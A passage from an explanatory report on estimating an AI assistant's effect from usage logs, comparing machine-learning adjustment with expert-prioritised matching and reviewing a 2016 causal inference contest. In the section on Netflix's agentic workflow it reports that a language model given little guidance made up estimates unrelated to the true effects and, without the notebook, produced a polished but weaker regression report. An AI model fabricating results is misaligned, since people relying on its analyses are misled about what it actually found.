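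The theory behind the standard errors requires the models to be reasonably accurate. A common condition is that their prediction errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of people, so the errors more than halve with sixteen times as much data. Ahrens and colleagues warn that many popular algorithms are not guaranteed to meet this condition at their default settings, and that no known method meets it for every complicated relationship among many covariates.

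### Super Learner with targeted maximum likelihood

An analyst who does not know which prediction algorithm suits the log can combine several using Super Learner. This method tests each algorithm on data it was not trained on, then chooses the weights that minimise the prediction error of the combination, for example 0.7 for boosted trees and 0.3 for linear regression.

Targeted maximum likelihood estimation then turns the predictions into an effect. Like the doubly robust score, it uses both an outcome model and a propensity model, but it corrects the predictions themselves instead of adding a correction at the end. With a numerical outcome, the steps are:

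1. Rescale the outcome so that the lowest observed value is 0 and the highest is 1.
2. Use Super Learner to predict each person's outcome with and without the treatment.
3. Use another Super Learner to estimate the propensity scores.
4. Compute a "clever covariate" for each person, which is 1/e(X) for the treated and −1/(1 − e(X)) for the untreated.
5. Hold the initial predictions fixed and estimate how strongly the clever covariate explains the remaining errors. The resulting coefficient is ε.
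6. Shift every prediction by ε times the clever covariate, on a logistic scale that keeps the result between 0 and 1.
7. Average the differences between the shifted predictions, and convert them back into the original units.

This version uses a single coefficient, as in *Machine learning for causal inference* (2020). Frank and Karim estimate separate coefficients for the treated and the untreated. If the initial predictions are already good, ε is close to 0 and the predictions change little.

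Extreme propensity scores distort the estimate less because the predictions stay within the observed range. If nobody in the firm finishes more than 40 tasks a week, no worker's predicted effect can exceed 40, whereas the doubly robust score in the example reached 102. Frank and Karim give this as a reason to prefer the method when overlap is weak. However, a shifted prediction for people who almost never adopt still rests on very few adopters.

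### Causal forests

Generalised random forests, which include causal forests, estimate an effect for each kind of person by comparing similar people. Unlike in matching, the algorithm learns what counts as similar.

The procedure first subtracts predictions of the outcome and the treatment from their actual values, as double machine learning does for treatments measured in amounts. *Generalized Random Forests* (2016) introduces this step, called centring, to remove the covariates' general influence on treatment and outcomes. The algorithm then grows many trees, each on a random subsample that it splits in half, as *Generalized Random Forests using Fixed-Point Trees* (2023) describes. With a subsample of 5,000 workers, it uses 2,500 to choose the tree's questions, and the other 2,500 supply the data for estimating effects. This "honest" splitting stops the algorithm from choosing a group because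 its members happened to have unusual results and then reporting those same results as the effect.

Each tree splits people where the estimated effect differs most between the two sides. If a worker with 40 hours of activity often ends up in the same final group as a colleague with 45 hours, the colleague gets a large weight when the forest estimates the worker's effect. The forest then regresses the centred outcomes on the centred treatment using these weights, and the slope is the estimated effect for people like that worker. *Leveraging machine learning to estimate individualized treatment effects in cluster-randomized trials* (2026) describes the result as a learned neighbourhood. Averaging the estimated effects over the adopters gives an estimate of the ATT.

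The trees are built to split on covariates that change the size of the effect, which need not be the confounders. For example, past output could strongly affect both adoption and later output while the assistant helped everyone equally. The trees would then be unlikely to split on past output, so centring has to remove the confounding. *Machine Learning Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2018) reports that centring can improve causal forests substantially when there is confounding. The standard software centres each person's data using predictions from trees that were not trained on it. *Comprehensive Causal Machine Learning* (2024) found in simulations that this left some bias that full cross-fitting removed.

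*Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (2015) reports that honest trees can in practice have a lower mean squared error than standard forests, although honest splitting seems to waste half of each subsample.

### Bayesian additive regression trees

In their basic form, Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) model only the outcome. *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (2017) traces their use for causal questions to the statistician Jennifer Hill. She pointed out in 2011 that if the covariates include every confounder, estimating an effect comes down to predicting outcomes with and without treatment, and BART was already known to predict well.

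The model adds up the predictions of many small trees. Each tree can use the treatment as well as the covariates, so one might split workers by whether they adopted the assistant and then by whether they had been active for more than 30 hours. Prior assumptions keep each tree small, so that no single tree dominates. The algorithm draws many sets of trees that are plausible given the data. For each draw, the analyst predicts every adopter's outcome with and without the assistant and averages the differences. The mean of these averages estimates the ATT, and their spread gives an interval. *Estimation of Causal Effects of Multiple Treatments in Observational Studies* (2020) uses this procedure to compare types of surgery.

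BART is appealing because it finds curves and interactions with little tuning, as *Estimation of causal effects of multiple treatments in healthcare database studies* (2020) argues. Its predictions are weaker where data are sparse, because each tree predicts a constant within each final group, so BART cannot continue a linear trend into a region with few observations. *Borrowing from Supplemental Sources to Estimate Causal Effects* (2020) therefore predicts that it will do poorly when confounding is strong. If nearly all of the busiest workers have adopted the assistant, BART has little basis for predicting what they would have done without it. A linear regression would continue the trend, though the trend may not hold there.

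BART can also need a lot of memory. Keele and Small could not fit it to data on 351,850 surgical patients on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. It also failed on a subgroup of 26,504 patients, because the model included a separate indicator for each of more than 450 hospitals.

The four methods model different things:

| Method | Models the outcome | Models the treatment | Source of the estimated effect |
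|---|---|---|---|
| Double machine learning | Yes | Yes | Average of corrected scores, or a regression on what the predictions leave over |
| Super Learner with targeted maximum likelihood | Yes | Yes | Differences between shifted outcome predictions |
| Generalised random forests | Yes | Yes | Weighted comparisons of centred outcomes among similar people |
| BART, basic form | Yes | No | Differences between outcome predictions |

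### The case for letting models decide

The main argument for these methods is that nobody knows the true shape of the relationships in a log. An expert may be confident that past output matters without knowing whether its influence levels off, or whether it matters more for engineers than for lawyers. Checking every combination by hand soon becomes impossible. In the hospital data that Ahrens and colleagues used, the eight control variables produced 3,072 combinations, for only 656 households. A flexible model searches for the combinations that improve its predictions.

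Such models can also use covariates that nobody would think to rank, including text. Ahrens and colleagues re-analysed data from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, to estimate how pay affected the time taken to fill a job. They used a language model to turn each job's title, description and keywords into numbers, and used these as covariates. A company could do the same with workers' project descriptions if they were written before time zero.

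Machine-learning adjustment can also give more precise estimates than matching. Weighting and outcome models can use every non-adopter, and outcome models also explain part of the variation in the outcome. If the covariates account for half of that variation, adjusting for them can cut the standard error by about 29%. Keele and Small often found narrower intervals with machine learning than with matching, which does not use outcomes during the design.

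### What the analyst still decides

Machine-learning adjustment still requires the analyst to make choices that can change the answer, although Keele and Small describe the methods as "black box" approaches designed to need little input. For their own comparison, they had to choose the covariates, three learners for Super Learner, the default tuning, whether to trim the data for BART, and the ATT as the estimand. "Black box" is a fair description of the fitted models, but the analyst's choices are as easy to write down as a manager's ranking.

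No algorithm can determine from the data alone whether a column is a confounder or a consequence of using the assistant. Young and Dillon advise including covariates generously, but only those that could be confounders. Liao and colleagues advise leaving variables that predict only adoption out of a match, and such variables also cause problems in machine-learning adjustment. For example, if the log shows who downloaded the assistant's installer the week before time zero, Super Learner would use this to predict adoption almost perfectly, pushing the propensity scores towards 0 and 1. Frank and Karim warn that the method cannot distinguish such a variable from a real confounder, because both are related to treatment.

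The choice of learners can matter even more. Ahrens and colleagues tried 12 learners on the Mechanical Turk data. The estimated change in the time to fill a job, for each 1% increase in pay, ranged from −3.9% to +2.1%. Both extremes came from neural networks that explained less than 4% of the variation in filling times among jobs not used to train them, and both had standard errors above 3. Three versions of boosted trees explained about 85% and gave estimates between −0.04% and −0.06%. A weighted combination of all 12 learners gave −0.05%.

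An analyst who fits outcome models has to use the outcomes, which matching would let her keep hidden, and she may be tempted to keep the learner that gives the estimate she likes best. She can guard against this by deciding in advance to choose learners by how well they predict unseen data, which does not depend on the size of the estimated effect.

Even ordinary choices can lead to different estimates. Frank and Karim re-analysed the heart catheter data and estimated that the procedure lengthened hospital stays by 2.73 days with their software's default learners and by 2.44 days with the learners Keele and Small had used. Keele and Small had found 2.01 days. Frank and Karim suggest that different covariates or random divisions of the data may explain the gap between the two teams' results. The confidence intervals overlap, so the three estimates do not contradict one another, but the difference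 might still matter to a hospital manager.

Each learner also has settings that control how closely it follows the data, such as the number and depth of its trees. *Machine learning in the social and health sciences* (2021) notes that even BART leaves the number of trees for the analyst to choose. Tuning means trying different settings and keeping those that predict best on data not used for training. Young and Dillon spent up to 100 seconds tuning each model and averaged 50 tuned versions of it. They found that badly tuned models could leave an estimate as biased as a simple comparison of averages.

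Trimming removes people with extreme propensity scores, so it requires a cut-off. Young and Dillon chose theirs with a formula that minimises the estimate's variance. They kept devices with scores between 0.026 and 0.974, which meant removing 32% of their non-randomised sample but only 8% of the devices that had the feature.

A small change in the cut-off can change which users the estimate describes. If the assistant again adds 2 tasks for heavy users and half a task for light users, the ATE is 0.8 tasks. Excluding users with propensity scores below 0.1 keeps all the light users, whose score is exactly 0.1. Raising the cut-off to 0.11 removes all 8,000 of them, and the estimated effect becomes 2 tasks. An employer who read that figure as the effect on the whole workforce would expect 2.5 times the actual average gain.

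### Netflix's agent for observational analyses

Much of this work is repetitive, and Netflix has given part of it to an AI agent. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run more than 100 analyses a month there since its release in June. A person writes a plan that names the treatment, the outcome and the possible confounders. A language model acting as the "actor" fills in a prepared notebook and runs it. The notebook computes cross-fitted doubly robust estimates and checks whether the groups' averages differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations and whether propensity scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. A language model acting as the "critic" then reviews and grades the output and suggests changes. The human analyst can inspect and rerun every step.

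Netflix used the agent to study whether trying a new type of entertainment made subscribers more likely to still be subscribed two months later. For comparison, the researchers gave the same plan to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the notebook. The model ran a linear regression and wrote a polished report. The agent, which used the same model, produced an estimate 25% as large as the regression's.

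The main reason was that the early adopters were unusual. Most subscribers had a tiny estimated chance of trying the new offering, so there was little overlap between adopters and non-adopters, and the agent followed its instructions to drop people with propensity scores outside 0.1 to 0.9. The smaller estimate therefore applies to subscribers who might plausibly have either tried the offering or not, and part of the gap may reflect that change of population rather than bias in the regression. Chou and colleagues found that the estimate changed little across a wide range of cut-offs. But there was no randomised trial to show the true effect, and InfoQ's *Netflix Open-Sources Agentic Workflow for Causal Inference* (2026) reports that the critic also flagged a failed placebo test. Such a test looks for an effect where there should be none, so a failure suggests that some confounding remained.

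The researchers ran a firmer test on 231 simulated datasets from a 2016 causal inference contest, for which the true effects were known. The critic, which was given the diagnostics but not the true effects, rated 192 of the agent's estimates satisfactory and 39 unsatisfactory. The satisfactory estimates had significantly smaller errors, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect closer to 95% of the time. This shows that the diagnostics can detect poor overlap and imbalance. The test could not show whether the agent detects missing confounders, because the simulated data included all of them.

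Chou and colleagues also tested how much guidance the language model needed. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same plan for ten of the simulated datasets, with five levels of help:

- the plan, a small sample of the data and the location of the full file;
- the plan with the full dataset pasted into the prompt;
- the ability to write and run its own code, with any estimator it liked;
- the same ability, with an instruction to use double machine learning;
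- the complete workflow, with its prepared notebook and diagnostics.

With the least help, the model made up estimates that had no correlation with the true effects. With the complete workflow, it recovered the truth in nine of the ten datasets and had the smallest errors and best-calibrated intervals of all five levels. Ten datasets is a small sample, but the comparison with the fourth level is still informative. At that level, the model was told to use double machine learning, which was the right kind of method, but it still had to choose the learners, tuning and trimming. It did better when people had already built most of those decisions into the notebook.

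## What agreement can show in theory

An estimate from a usage log can be wrong for several reasons, and agreement between two methods is evidence against only some of them. Zhao, Keele and Small (2019), in *Comment*, split the error of any such estimate into parts, in an informal equation that Keele and Small reuse:

estimate − true effect = hidden bias + misspecification bias + statistical noise

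Hidden bias comes from confounders that the log does not record, such as deadlines. Misspecification bias comes from adjusting incorrectly for recorded confounders. Noise comes from having a limited number of workers and, unlike hidden bias, shrinks as the sample grows.

Now write this equation once for matching and once for machine learning, and subtract one from the other. The true effect drops out. If both methods use the same covariates in full and aim at the same estimand, the hidden bias drops out too:

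estimate A − estimate B = difference in misspecification bias + difference in noise

The gap between the two estimates would therefore be the same whether the hidden bias was zero or ten tasks a week.

### Why flexible methods reach the same number

To find the ATT, an analyst needs to know what adopters would have finished without the assistant, and no log contains this. Every method of adjustment substitutes the output of non-adopters with the same covariates. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, call the result the covariate-adjusted difference:

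covariate-adjusted difference = E(Y | D = 1) − E( E(Y | D = 0, X) | D = 1 )

The last term takes the average output of non-adopters with each set of covariates, and averages it over the covariates that adopters have. Given overlap, the log contains everything needed to estimate it. Both approaches do so, if they are flexible enough:

1. In matching, each adopter's partner comes to have the same covariates as she does, as the pool of non-adopters grows and the limits on imbalance tighten. The partners' average output then approaches the last term.
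2. A flexible outcome model trained on non-adopters approaches their true average output for each set of covariates. Averaging its predictions over the adopters gives the same term.
3. Weighting gives the non-adopters the adopters' mix of covariates, which leads to the same term again, as does a doubly robust combination of the two models.

None of these steps uses unconfoundedness. That assumption matters only when the analyst calls the result the ATT. Subtracting the ATT from the covariate-adjusted difference leaves

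hidden bias = E( E(Y(0) | D = 1, X) − E(Y(0) | D = 0, X) | D = 1 )

The bias from unrecorded differences between workers is how much more work adopters would have finished than comparable non-adopters if nobody had used the assistant. It depends on the workers and on what the log records about them, not on the algorithm used to estimate the effect.

Matching and weighting are also closely related. Suppose an analyst estimating the ATE matches each of the firm's 7,200 light non-adopters to several of its 800 light adopters. Each adopter then represents herself and, on average, 9 non-adopters, so she counts as 10 people, the same weight that inverse-probability weighting gave her. Lin, Ding and Han (2021), in *Estimation based on nearest neighbor matching*, prove that the two methods' weights agree more generally if the number of partners per person grows with the sample at a suitable rate.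 With a regression correction, this kind of matching is doubly robust, and they describe it as a precursor of double machine learning.

Real analyses may fall short of these conditions. Imbens and Xu warn that matching on many covariates is prone to large biases. A manager's fixed limits on differences between the groups can also leave some bias, however large the firm is. If the limits let the groups differ by 0.2 standard deviations in tenure, and the correlation between tenure and output is 0.3, the remaining bias is 0.06 standard deviations of output.

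Machine-learning adjustment is also reliable only under certain conditions. In the more complex of two scenarios that Naimi et al. (2023) tested, machine-learning methods that modelled only the outcome or only the treatment were at least as biased as misspecified conventional models. The only approach that gave negligible bias and accurate confidence intervals combined a doubly robust estimator with sample splitting, a rich set of algorithms and explicit interactions between confounders.

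### An unlogged deadline

In the firm of 10,000, the true effect is one task a week. Suppose an unlogged deadline again adds 2 tasks, but now affects 60% of adopters and 20% of non-adopters, among both heavy and light users. Deadlines then add an average of 1.2 tasks to adopters' output and 0.4 to non-adopters'.

| Computer use before adoption | Tasks a week, adopters | Tasks a week, others | Difference |
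|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 22.2 | 20.4 | 1.8 |
| Light | 12.2 | 10.4 | 1.8 |

Matching adopters to non-adopters with the same level of use, heavy or light, gives an estimated effect of 1.8 tasks. An outcome model trained on the non-adopters predicts 20.4 tasks for heavy users without the assistant and 10.4 for light users. Adopters complete an average of 1.8 more tasks than the model predicts. A doubly robust correction doesn't change this estimate, because the model's errors already average zero among both heavy and light non-adopters. The true effect is 1 task, so both methods overestimate it by the same amount.

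The usual diagnostics would look good. Heavy users make up 56% of both matched groups, and the propensity scores of 0.5 and 0.1 allow enough overlap. If the standard deviation among workers of the same kind is 4 tasks, the 95% confidence interval from matching runs from about 1.5 to 2.1, which excludes the true effect. In a firm ten times the size, it would run from about 1.7 to 1.9, so more data would only narrow the interval around the wrong estimate.

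If the log had recorded deadlines, the analyst could have compared adopters with non-adopters separately among people who had a deadline and people who didn't. Both comparisons would give 1. In *Long Story Short*, Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021) call the 1.8 a "short" parameter, which adjusts only for recorded covariates, and the 1 a "long" parameter, which also adjusts for the missing confounder. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025), a case study from the travel site Booking.com, applies this distinction to the ATT. Machine learning can estimate the short parameter very accurately without getting any closer to the long one. Several methods have also agreed on a wrong answer in practice, both in job-training data that Imbens and Xu re-analysed and for one of the two outcomes in Young and Dillon's Windows study.

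Keele and Small treat hidden bias as the same across the methods they compare, which is right only if the methods use the recorded covariates in the same way. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that a missing confounder can cause more bias when the covariates explain more of the variation in treatment.

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 workers who look alike in the log, half have a deadline and, independently, half have received an email inviting them to try the assistant. A deadline raises a worker's output by two tasks. The adoption rate is 10% among workers with neither, 40% with only the deadline, 60% with only the email and 90% with both. Overall, 65% of adopters and 35% of non-adopters have a deadline, so a method that ignores the email overestimates the assistant's effect by 0.6 tasks. Among workers who received the email, 60% of adopters and 20% of non-adopters have a deadline. Among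 those who did not, the figures are 80% and 40%. The gap is 40 percentage points in both groups, so a method that adjusts for the email overestimates the effect by 0.8 tasks.

Liao and colleagues give this magnification as their reason for leaving such covariates out of a match, and *bias amplification and bias unmasking* analyses it in detail. A manager who left the email out of the match would get 1.6, and a model that used it would get 1.8. The disagreement would be a weak sign of hidden bias, although even the better estimate is 60% too high.

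### How far agreement should move a belief

Agreement can therefore carry a little information about hidden bias. Bayes' rule shows how little, using probabilities that are purely illustrative. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that an estimate is free of serious hidden bias. She expects the two methods to agree with probability 0.90 if it is, and 0.85 if it is not. After they agree, her belief should be

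0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 0.51

so it rises from 50% to about 51%. Disagreement would have lowered it to 40%. Running more methods on the same log would not help much. Even if she wrongly counted five such agreements as independent evidence, she would reach only 57%.

By the same calculation, agreement is much stronger evidence against misspecification. Suppose the methods agree with probability 0.90 if both handle the recorded covariates well, but only 0.30 if at least one does not. Agreement then raises a 50% belief that both handle them well to 75%.

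The second probability depends on whether the methods would fail in different ways. If the analyst gives both methods monthly totals, neither can detect that a worker's output began to rise in the last week of the month. If the log wrongly records some users as non-users, both methods compare the wrong groups. And if the analyst classifies workers by their activity after adoption, as in the earlier example, both will estimate that the assistant reduces adopters' output by 1.2 tasks a week.

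### Tracing a disagreement

When the methods disagree, the analyst should first check whether they describe the same people. In the earlier example where 400 heavy adopters had no match, matching would give 1.1 and machine learning, which keeps every adopter, would give 1.3. Both estimates would be correct because they describe different groups. If the analyst reruns the machine-learning method on only the 1,400 matched adopters, the gap should close. When Young and Dillon compared their log with a trial, they similarly applied the same propensity-score limits to both samples.

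Poor overlap can be mistaken for a difference in estimands, because in both cases dropping people changes the results. If nearly all of the busiest workers have adopted, there are few similar non-adopters to compare them with. Each method then extrapolates differently, and the estimates can differ widely. The analyst can trim the sample to the region where adopters and non-adopters overlap, and apply every method to the same people. If the estimates then move closer together, poor overlap was probably the cause. If they all shift by a similar amount, the effect is probably different for the people who remain. Imbens and Xu think trimming often matters more than the choice of method when overlap is poor.

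A badly tuned model predicts poorly for workers it was not trained on. Young and Dillon found that some flexible models at their default settings predicted much less of the variation in treatment and outcomes than a simple linear regression did. An analyst who finds such a model should retune it for better predictions and check whether its estimate moves closer to those of the other methods. If she instead keeps tuning until the methods agree, their agreement is no evidence that the estimates are right.

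The experts' ranking is another possible cause of disagreement. Keele and Small planned for this by choosing three dissimilar machine-learning methods. They would look for the reason in the method if only one disagreed with the match, but if all three did, they would suspect the ranking and match again without it. If the new estimate moved towards the machine-learning results, that would confirm that the ranking had caused the disagreement.

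This test cannot show which estimate is better. A ranking might do harm by giving priority to the email or tolerating a large gap in past output, or it might help by leaving out a variable that the models should not have used. Hernán (2019), in *Comment*, argues that sound causal inference needs subject-matter knowledge of the problem's causal structure as well as good data analysis. Dorie, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Rejoinder*, reply that analysts could build such knowledge into any of the best-performing methods, and that experts are sometimes wrong. Settling a particular case requires finding out what the variable in question measures and how it came to be related to adoption.

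Any remaining gap between the two estimates may be noise. To check, the analyst can repeat both analyses on many random subsamples of workers, record the gap each time, and rescale the spread of those gaps to the full sample size. If the original gap is well within that spread, noise is enough to explain it.

### Why overlapping intervals are not enough

Two estimates can be statistically indistinguishable simply because both are imprecise. Researchers often say that estimates agree because their confidence intervals overlap, and Keele and Small wrote that the first of their four possible outcomes, in which the estimates and intervals are not statistically distinguishable, "requires little explanation". Suppose matching gives 1.0 tasks a week, with an interval from −1.0 to 3.0, and machine learning gives 2.5, with an interval from 0.5 to 4.5. The intervals overlap a great deal. Yet if a licence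 pays for itself at 1.5 tasks a week, it is worth buying under the machine-learning estimate but not under the matching estimate.

Overlap between confidence intervals is also a poor test of whether two estimates differ. *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap* (Schenker and Gentleman, 2001) compares it with the standard significance test. For two independent estimates with equal standard errors, the 95% intervals overlap until the estimates are 3.9 standard errors apart, but the standard test detects a difference at 2.8.

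Matching and machine-learning estimates from the same log are correlated because they share most of their data and therefore much of their noise. If their correlation is 0.9, a gap of 0.9 standard errors between them is statistically significant, even though about three-quarters of each confidence interval overlaps with the other.

To show that two estimates are equivalent, the analyst needs a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. *Assessing Correspondence Between Experimental and Nonexperimental Estimates in Within-Study Comparisons* (Steiner and Wong, 2018) discusses the related problem of deciding when an observational estimate corresponds to a trial's. The hypothetical firm might decide that a difference of 0.3 tasks a week would not change its plans. The analyst then estimates the difference between the methods with a 90% confidence interval, which corresponds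 to testing each side of the margin at the 5% level. She calls the estimates equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −0.3 and 0.3.

| Difference between methods | Standard error of the difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.06 to 0.26 | Equivalent |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.23 to 0.43 | Undecided |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.22 to 0.28 | Equivalent, though statistically different |
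| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.34 to 0.66 | Not equivalent |

A significance test would find no significant difference in the second row, and many analysts would report that as agreement. The employer has to fix the equivalence margin before anyone sees the estimates, because afterwards it is easy to justify one just wide enough for them to agree. In a large enough firm, the two estimates of 1.8 in the deadline example would easily pass the equivalence test. Passing can justify a claim of agreement, but only evidence from outside the comparison, such as a placebo test, can reveal much about hidden bias.

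### The best case for agreement

Misspecification remains an unsolved source of error. Dorie and colleagues accept that hidden bias is probably often larger in practice, but they point out that several popular methods did badly in their contest even though the simulated data had no hidden confounders. They see good reason to tackle one problem at a time. A researcher who has removed hidden bias through clever design may still have to adjust for covariates, and can get this wrong.

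Comparing the two approaches can also reveal a recorded variable that the models give too little weight. Suppose a smaller firm has 100 adopters and 400 non-adopters, and a log with 200 columns. One column records which workers are on call. There are 10 in each group, and they finish 3 more tasks a week than other workers. With a standard deviation of 4 tasks, the extra output of the 10 on-call non-adopters is about 2.3 standard errors from zero. If all 200 columns were irrelevant, about four would look this important by chance, so a regression designed to ignore weak predictors might well drop the on-call column. Because 10% of adopters but only 2.5% of non-adopters are on call, an estimate based on the regression without it would be about 0.2 tasks a week too high.

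A manager who knows the rota could require on-call workers to be matched with each other, which removes this error. The gap between the two estimates would then give the analyst a reason to check the on-call column and put it back into the model. A doubly robust method would be less likely to omit the column, because on-call duty also predicts adoption. But a propensity model can also miss a variable when there are few adopters and many columns.

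Agreement is most informative when there is already good reason to think that hidden bias is small. Imbens and Xu consider adjustment most credible when researchers understand what determines who gets treated and have measured it. If the firm had offered the assistant by lottery, with odds that depended only on job grade and office, and everyone offered it had used it, the log would contain every confounder. The main remaining dangers would be misspecification and noise, and close agreement between two methods would be good evidence that the estimate was right. When workers decide for themselves whether to open the assistant, often because of what they have to finish that week, the same agreement is much weaker evidence.

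## A simulation contest and five re-analysed studies

In a real study nobody knows the true effect, so statisticians usually compare methods of adjustment on simulated data, where they choose the effect themselves. Machine learning did well in a 2016 contest of this kind. Keele and Small thought the contest had given experts almost nothing to work with. They made their own comparison using five completed studies in which experts had set the priorities for matching.

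### How the contest worked

People who invent a method usually choose the data and the rival methods for testing it, and they know their own method best. Dorie, Hill and colleagues tried to avoid this in a contest for the 2016 Atlantic Causal Inference Conference. They made the data, and other researchers supplied the methods (*Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference*, 2017).

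The contest used real covariates from a large study of pregnancies between 1959 and 1974. The organisers set up an imaginary twin study of how birth weight affects a child's IQ, and kept 4,802 records and 58 covariates that a researcher might plausibly adjust for.

The treatment and the outcome were simulated. One randomly generated formula set each child's chance of treatment, given the covariates, and another set the child's outcomes with and without treatment. The organisers varied five features of these formulas:

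- how far the relationships departed from straight lines;
- the share of children treated, with a target of about 35% or 65%;
- whether some untreated children were unlike any treated child;
- how much the effect of treatment varied between children;
- "alignment", the extent to which the same covariates, in the same form, influenced both treatment and outcome.

Low alignment means few of the 58 covariates are confounders. A method that concentrates on strong predictors of treatment may then adjust mainly for variables that do not matter for bias.

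These features could be combined in 216 ways. The organisers kept 77 of them, leaving out cases they considered trivial or redundant, such as simple linear models. They generated 100 datasets from each, or 7,700 in all. In every dataset the covariates included all the confounders, and every treated child had comparable untreated children. The task was to estimate the ATT for the children in the dataset.

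The contest had two divisions. In the do-it-yourself division, contestants analysed 20 datasets by any means they liked. In the automated division, they submitted a program that the organisers ran on all 7,700 datasets. The published results cover fifteen methods in each division.

The organisers judged the automated methods on several measures, with errors expressed in standard deviations of the outcome. Bias was the average error, in which overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. Root mean squared error avoids this cancelling and gives extra weight to large errors. Coverage was the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect. The organisers also compared computing time and the length of the intervals, since a method can achieve good coverage by reporting very wide ones. They judged the do-it-yourself entries mainly on bias and root mean squared error, because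 20 datasets are too few to estimate coverage well.

### What did well

Four automated entries had notably low bias and root mean squared error: BART, Super Learner with targeted maximum likelihood, and two entries that chose between or combined several prediction models. All four modelled the outcome flexibly, and this feature accounted for most of the differences in average performance between methods. Entries that concentrated on modelling the treatment flexibly did less well. BART did well although it models only the outcome, whereas methods of that type did poorly in the simulations of Naimi et al.

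The confidence intervals performed less well. BART's 95% intervals contained the true effect about 82% of the time and Super Learner's about 83%, so they missed it more than three times as often as they should have. After the contest, the organisers added the targeting step to BART, which brought coverage close to 95% but made the intervals about 50% longer. Dorie and colleagues report in their reply to commentators that another researcher later raised coverage to 91.9% without the targeting step, by running BART from several starting points, giving it the propensity score as an extra covariate and reporting symmetric intervals. Adding the targeting step to that version raised coverage by less than one percentage point and increased the root mean squared error from 0.016 to 0.022.

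On the 20 datasets that every method analysed, the two best entries came from the do-it-yourself division, so the results do not show that automation itself was an advantage. Both entries combined boosted trees for the outcome and the treatment with weights that balanced the covariates exactly. Dorie and colleagues are reluctant to rank methods on 20 datasets, but the result suggests that flexible modelling mattered more than automation. Some of the automated entries were also weak. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes two of the contest's organisers, classes six of the fifteen as naive or older methods.

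The ranking can also make the differences between methods look larger than they were. Most methods had a bias and a root mean squared error of about 0.05 standard deviations or less, which is less than a tenth of the median true effect of 0.68.

The organisers tried to predict each method's error from features an analyst could observe, such as how well a linear regression fitted the outcome. These features rarely explained more than 10% of the variation in a method's errors. Inspecting a usage log would therefore give an analyst little basis for choosing between the leading methods.

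Organisers of later contests have treated the original problem as largely solved. *Rejoinder*, the 2019 reply, mentions two further contests in which BART was again a top performer. *More Treatments More Problems* (2026), which describes this year's contest, notes that machine-learning methods now do quite well in such settings. This year's organisers instead asked contestants to estimate several effects at once.

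Analysts still have to choose good methods and program them correctly. Perrett and colleagues gave the 2016 contest instructions 20 times to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an OpenAI coding model that newer models have since overtaken. Of the resulting 20 programs, three failed to run, eight performed about as well as the middling human entries, and none matched the best. Two had root mean squared errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations. They traced the extreme errors to conceptual mistakes, such as weighting the sample incorrectly. None of the programs used BART, although it had done well in the contest.

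### Columns without names

Karavani, El-Hay and colleagues (2019), who took part in the contest, point out in *Comment: Causal Inference Competitions* that the organisers had masked the columns, so contestants did not know what the covariates were. Contestants could search for the confounders with an algorithm or adjust for every covariate, but knowing a great deal about pregnancy and IQ gave them no advantage.

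Printing the covariates' names would not have solved the problem, because random formulas determined how each one affected treatment and outcome. An expert who prioritised the mother's education would have been right only by chance. Dorie and colleagues explain that they would otherwise have had to invent a scientific theory for contestants to guess, or use an existing one and favour the teams that knew it.

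The contest also included very little matching. Only one automated entry used it, pairing people on a propensity score from a simple logistic regression, and it came tenth of the fifteen on root mean squared error. A few do-it-yourself entries matched in other ways, but nobody could rank the covariates by what they meant. The contest therefore provides much evidence on how prediction models compare, but almost none on expert-prioritised matching.

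Hernán adds that the simulated data omitted the situations in which expertise matters most. For example, low birth weight might not affect IQ but be a sign of harmful events in the womb that do. If nobody had recorded those events, every method in the contest would show an effect that does not exist. Or the dataset might exclude children with missing IQ scores, when both birth weight and the mother's IQ influenced whose scores were missing. No method of analysis could detect the resulting bias from the data alone. Hernán accepts that the organisers had little choice, since nobody would learn anything from a contest in which every entry must fail. But he cautions researchers who look to such contests for practical advice that the methods are solving an idealised problem.

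### An unusually hard test of adjustment

Keele and Small also worried that the simulated data might contain more misspecification than most real data. The organisers had deliberately looked for cases in which simple methods fail. Only 6 of the 77 settings started from a linear model of the outcome, and the others allowed jumps, kinks or an exponential term.

The effects of treatment also varied widely between children. In the median dataset, their standard deviation was 0.73, slightly more than the median average effect of 0.68. If effects with that average and spread followed a bell curve, treatment would harm about 18% of children and help the rest. An AI assistant's effects might be that mixed, but those of many treatments are not. The contest shows which methods work well when adjustment is difficult, but not how often adjustment is difficult.

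Zhao, Keele and Small did not generally dispute the results in their published comment. According to Dorie and colleagues' summary, they were concerned that winning a contest does not make a method ready for use. They argued that study design and close work with subject experts matter more than the choice of model. They also preferred to test methods against randomised trials, which they compared to experiments in living organisms, while they compared simulations to experiments in test tubes.

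The organisers asked in reply what evidence would be enough. They pointed out that good designs also have weaknesses, since even randomised trials lose participants and include people who ignore their assignment. A comparison with a trial covers only one situation, often an artificial one with university students and a short follow-up. In some such comparisons, nobody can tell whether a wrong estimate comes from hidden bias or from poor modelling. The organisers wanted the successful methods to supplement good design, not replace it.

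Karavani and colleagues proposed a contest, modelled on those for predicting protein structures, that might satisfy both sides. Organisers would find randomised trials whose results were about to appear, and give contestants each trial's protocol and a suitable observational database. Contestants could consult experts, choose the covariates and define the groups before estimating anything. Independent assessors would then compare the estimates with the trial's results. Dorie and colleagues welcomed the idea. The contest would be expensive, and each trial would provide only one case.

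### Five studies in which experts had set the priorities

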